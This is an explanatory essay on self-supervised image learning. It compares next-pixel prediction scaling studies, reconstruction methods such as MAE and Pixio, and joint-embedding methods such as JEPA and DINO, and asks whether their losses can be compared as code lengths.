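Google DeepMind published a larger study of next-pixel prediction in November 2025 and presented a revised version at the ICML conference in 2026. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained 105 transformers on 300 million varied images, 35 each at 16 by 16, 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 pixels. At each resolution they set five computing budgets and tried seven model shapes with each. Under a fixed budget, a larger model can be trained on fewer images, so the best size lies in the middle. Comparing the best size across budgets shows how fast the model and its training data should grow as the budget increases.

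The researchers looked for the best size by next-pixel loss, by linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, and by how well a model could complete a photograph from its top half. They measured the completions with a Fréchet distance computed like FID but from DINOv2's activations.

For the lowest loss at 32 by 32 pixels, a model needed more than 400 pixels of training data per parameter, while language models need about 20 tokens per parameter. Yan and colleagues put the difference at 10 to 20 times over the range of budgets, and they attribute it to how little meaning a single pixel carries. A grey pixel could belong to a cat, a car or the sky, so it conveys much less than the word "cat" does.

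The best way to spend more computing power, C, depended on the standard:

| Standard | Best model size grows as | Best amount of data grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Next-pixel loss | C^0.55 | C^0.45 |
| Classification | C^0.56 | C^0.44 |
| Completing pictures | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |

Loss and classification nearly agree, so a developer who used loss to decide how fast to enlarge the model would do almost as well at recognition. Generation calls for more data and a smaller model. For a budget of 10²⁴ operations, the projected best model for classification has 40 billion parameters and sees 4.1 billion images, while the best one for completing pictures has 10 billion parameters and sees 16.4 billion. (The paper's summary says that data must grow three to five times faster for generation, but the growth rates in the table are much closer than that. The projected amounts of data differ by a factor of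 about 2.5 to 4.)

Increasing the resolution from 16 by 16 to 32 by 32 pixels clearly improved classification. Going on to 64 by 64 helped classification only slightly, while completions kept getting better. At higher resolutions, it also worked better to put more of any extra computing power into a larger model and less into more images.

Yan and colleagues then projected how accurate the best classifiers would be with much larger budgets:

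| Operations | 16×16 pixels | 32×32 pixels | 64×64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 43.1% | 60.1% | 62.7% |
| 10²³ | 48.8% | 69.6% | 73.8% |
| 10²⁴ | 54.4% | 79.0% | 84.9% |

On this projection, a model would need about 3.6×10²³ operations to reach 80% at 64 by 64 pixels. Yan and colleagues report that two established methods achieve comparable accuracy with far less computation. DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv2, takes 2.1×10²⁰ operations. The masked autoencoder (MAE), which hides three-quarters of a photograph's patches and learns to fill them in, takes 4.6×10²⁰. Next-pixel prediction would need about 1,700 times as much computation as DINO and 800 times as much as MAE.

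The comparison may be generous to MAE, because the projections for next-pixel prediction assume no fine-tuning. MAE's accuracy is about 70% without fine-tuning and 84% with it, according to *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024). The projections are also long extrapolations. A model trained with five times as much computation as any model used for the fit was right 46.41% of the time, almost exactly the predicted 46.39%, but 10²⁴ operations is nearly 3,000 times what that model used. The 64-by-64 projection adds 11 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computation, which would take it past 100% before 10²⁶ operations, so accuracy must eventually rise more slowly.

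Even so, the study shows inefficiency more than failure, because next-pixel prediction kept getting better at recognition as far as anyone tested it. Yan and colleagues call the necessary computation, 10²⁴ operations, impractical today but expect it to become feasible within five years. Yet training Llama 3 70B took about ten times as much, so a large company could already do it. It has little reason to, since other methods give similar accuracy with about a thousandth of the computation.

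Much of the extra computation probably comes from handling one pixel at a time. MAE also predicts pixels, but in patches, and most of its network processes only the visible quarter of the photograph. *Parallel Rollout Approximation for Pixel-Space Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) reports a linear-probe accuracy of 68.8% for a model trained only to generate pictures in pixel space, which is higher than the accuracy of a similar generator that works with latent codes.

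### Bits of unequal use

The loss weights every bit equally, but some bits are far more useful than others. Burfoot regarded computer vision as computer graphics in reverse. Graphics software turns a description of a scene into pixels. The description is much shorter than the pixels, so a good compressor of pictures should recover it. But much of that description may not matter for recognising the image.

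A program can learn to play a shooting game from the picture on the screen. Game designers often texture the walls and ground with noise functions, which turn a few settings into endless random-looking detail. An ideal compressor would work out the settings and regenerate the texture exactly. That calculation is usually far too hard, so a real compressor does a lot of work to model the texture slightly better for small savings, even though a player could switch the texture off and play just as well.

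But the texture would dominate the score, as pixel noise does in photographs. If the texture takes three million bits per frame, predicting it 0.1% better saves 3,000 bits. Finding an opponent helps the model predict the opponent's own pixels, but that might save only a few hundred bits.

Balestriero and LeCun measured a related mismatch in photographs. They used principal component analysis, which splits the variation in a set of pictures into separate patterns and ranks them by how much of the variance each accounts for. The top patterns are mostly broad areas of light and dark, and the lower ones contain finer detail. A classifier trained on photographs reduced to the top patterns, which held 90% of the variance, was right 45% of the time. A classifier trained on only the bottom patterns, which held 20% of the variance, was right 55% of the time. Some fine detail therefore distinguishes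 one object from another, even though it makes up a small part of the variance.

A network trained to reconstruct pictures with squared error as its loss first learns the patterns that explain the most variance in the pixels. Balestriero and LeCun think this is why such networks keep getting better at recognition long after their reconstructions look good. They also found that networks with the same reconstruction error ranged from 50% to almost 90% accuracy on ten ImageNet categories. The mismatch between reconstruction and recognition was small for pictures without backgrounds and grew with resolution and the number of categories.

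Squared error exaggerates the problem compared with a true code length. Suppose one pattern has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1, and a model learns to predict 99% of the variance in either. Learning the first reduces the squared error by 99, and learning the second reduces it by 0.99. But if the model also adjusts its estimate of the remaining error, learning either one shortens the code by 3.3 bits, because the saving depends only on the fraction of variance predicted. AIM and MAE both use squared error, so some of their difficulty with faint patterns may come from treating the size of the errors as fixed.

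### Predicting a summary of the image

Yann LeCun has argued for years that models should stop predicting pixels. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a model predicts a learned summary of the hidden part of a picture. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) describes a network, the context encoder, that turns the visible part of the picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. A second encoder does the same for the hidden part, and a predictor estimates the second embedding from the first. The loss is the squared distance between the estimated and actual embeddings. No part of the system turns an embedding back into pixels.

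This lets the encoders leave out whatever nobody could predict, such as the exact position of each leaf. But they could also leave out everything by giving every picture the same embedding, in which case prediction would be perfect and the model would have learned nothing. To prevent this collapse, many systems make the second encoder a copy of the first that is updated slowly rather than trained directly. Others push the embeddings of different pictures apart.

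*Rejuvenating image-GPT as Strong Visual Representation Learners* (2023) takes an intermediate approach. It keeps Image GPT's next-token method but replaces the pixels with "semantic tokens", which are meant to represent the content of a region. The choice of tokens matters, since El-Nouby and colleagues found that two simpler kinds both gave worse recognition than pixels.

### When irrelevant features are strong

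In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used simplified linear models to prove when each approach has the advantage. Each picture in their analysis contains a few important features and some irrelevant ones, such as the background. Reconstruction learns to restore the original picture from an altered copy, while joint embedding learns to give two altered copies of a picture similar embeddings.

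The model learns from the alterations which features it can ignore. α measures how strongly the alterations vary the irrelevant features, with α = 1 meaning that they add as much random variation as those features already have. A model that learns from labels can make up for poor alterations with more data, but without labels, both methods need α to exceed a threshold, however many pictures there are.

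The thresholds are easiest to compare with one important feature of variance s and one irrelevant feature of variance g. Suppose the alterations also disturb the important feature by adding a variance of t to it. The conditions for finding the important feature are then

reconstruction: α² > (g/s)(1 + t/s) − 1

joint embedding: α² > t/s.

If t is half of s, joint embedding needs α² above 0.5, however strong the irrelevant feature is. Reconstruction needs no help from the alterations if the irrelevant feature has a quarter of the important one's variance, but it needs α² above 5 if the irrelevant feature has four times the variance. The two methods have the same threshold when g equals s, so reconstruction has the advantage when the irrelevant feature is weaker than the important one, and joint embedding does when it is stronger. With many features, reconstruction can have the advantage for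 some and joint embedding for others, and the theorem then favours neither method.

This happens because an embedding can hold only limited information. Reconstruction fills it with the features that reduce pixel error most, while joint embedding keeps the features that survive the alterations, even if they are faint. Joint embedding therefore still relies on someone to choose alterations that change the irrelevant features and leave the important ones mostly intact.

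The theorem covers only linear models, but test results on deep networks were consistent with it. Van Assel and colleagues damaged photographs from 100 ImageNet categories with pixelation, noise or blur. Between the mildest and most severe damage, MAE's accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% of its initial value, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, another joint-embedding method.

### A closer look at one failure

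A small experiment in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko, 2026) shows how easily such a comparison can mislead. It simulates a hidden signal of four numbers that changes smoothly over time, and an irrelevant process, also of four numbers. A model receives only 20 measurements that mix the two, and summarises each set of measurements in four numbers. The experiment then tests how well a linear probe can recover the signal from that summary.

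With little noise, JEPA and an autoencoder, which learns by reconstruction, both did reasonably well. As the irrelevant process got stronger, the autoencoder's R² fell to about zero while JEPA's stayed high. That gap alone isn't clear support for LeCun, because JEPA was learning to predict the next moment and the autoencoder was not. When Potapov and colleagues gave the autoencoder the same task, its R² recovered to between 0.1 and 0.2. Four random combinations of the measurements still did better, so reconstruction did hurt performance.

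In principal component analysis, the first four components did about as badly as the autoencoder because the strong irrelevant process dominated them. Components five to eight recovered the signal better than JEPA did and were more stable at high noise. The analysis separated signal from noise very well using variance alone, but variance could not be used to identify which components held the signal.

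The researchers therefore built an autoencoder with room for more than four numbers and had it learn which four were easiest to predict over time. It matched or beat JEPA at most noise levels, but had trouble when there was no noise, because the absence of noise is also easy to predict. The test was a simple linear simulation in which the researchers knew how many numbers the signal had, so the results may not carry over to photographs. Still, they suggest why next-pixel models keep improving as they grow. A model stores the strongest patterns first, and with more room it can also store the useful ones.

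The internal layers of large image models fit this account. In Image GPT, the best layer for recognition was near the middle of the network. In the largest AIM model, it was the 20th of 32 layers, which reached 84.0% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for the last layer. The later layers apparently turn what the model has recognised back into pixels.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, applied this in Pixio, Meta's improved version of MAE. They gave it a deeper decoder, the part that restores the pixels, so that more of the encoder's capacity could go to representing what the picture shows. They also hid larger blocks, because MAE could often fill a small gap by copying the patches next to it. They trained Pixio on two billion images from the web.

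Pixio matched or beat DINOv3, a leading joint-embedding model, on most tests of judging depth, reconstructing scenes in three dimensions and outlining objects. On one set of indoor photographs, its typical error in depth was 0.27 metres, against 0.32 for DINOv3, although Pixio had fewer parameters. It did worse on one test with driving scenes, which were rare in its training data. Most of these tasks depend on fine detail. A shadow, for example, may help in working out how far away a dog is but be irrelevant to recognising it as a dog. The researchers gave little attention to naming objects, where joint embedding has usually done best.

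### Why the joint-embedding loss is not a code length

Someone choosing between Pixio and DINOv3 can't compare their losses. DINOv3's joint-embedding loss is not a code length for the image, because a receiver couldn't reconstruct the image from the embedding. Each joint-embedding model also predicts its own embeddings, so the losses of two such models are measured on different data, and those data change during training.

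Even the scale of the loss is arbitrary. Halving every number in a model's embeddings and adjusting its predictor to match cuts the squared error to a quarter without changing the information in the embeddings. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that when the prediction error is low, any reversible linear transformation of the embeddings leaves the loss nearly unchanged. A collapsed model has the lowest possible loss even though it has learned nothing.

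The version of JEPA by Giakoumoglou and colleagues comes closer to a code. It learns a probability distribution over embeddings instead of making a single prediction, because a hidden patch of a street scene could contain a fire hydrant, a pedestrian or a traffic signal. Its loss comes from a bound on the log-likelihood of the embedding. But the loss still scores embeddings that the model itself produces, so it doesn't account for anything in the picture that they omit.

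Researchers therefore compare joint-embedding models by how well they do on tasks, usually with a probe. *LeJEPA* (2025) reports a partial exception. Its loss combines the prediction error with a penalty that keeps the embeddings from collapsing. Across many training runs with different settings, the models' ranking by loss correlated at about 85% with their ranking by accuracy, and an adjusted version of the loss reached nearly 99%. A developer could use the loss to choose settings without labelled pictures, but not to compare LeJEPA with a model that has a different loss.

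Code length can still be used to compare the two kinds of model by encoding the labels instead of the pictures, as in Blier and Ollivier's test on handwritten digits. The prequential code would learn to predict the labels from each frozen model's activations, a method that works equally well for Pixio and DINOv3. As with conditional epiplexity, someone first has to choose the labels.
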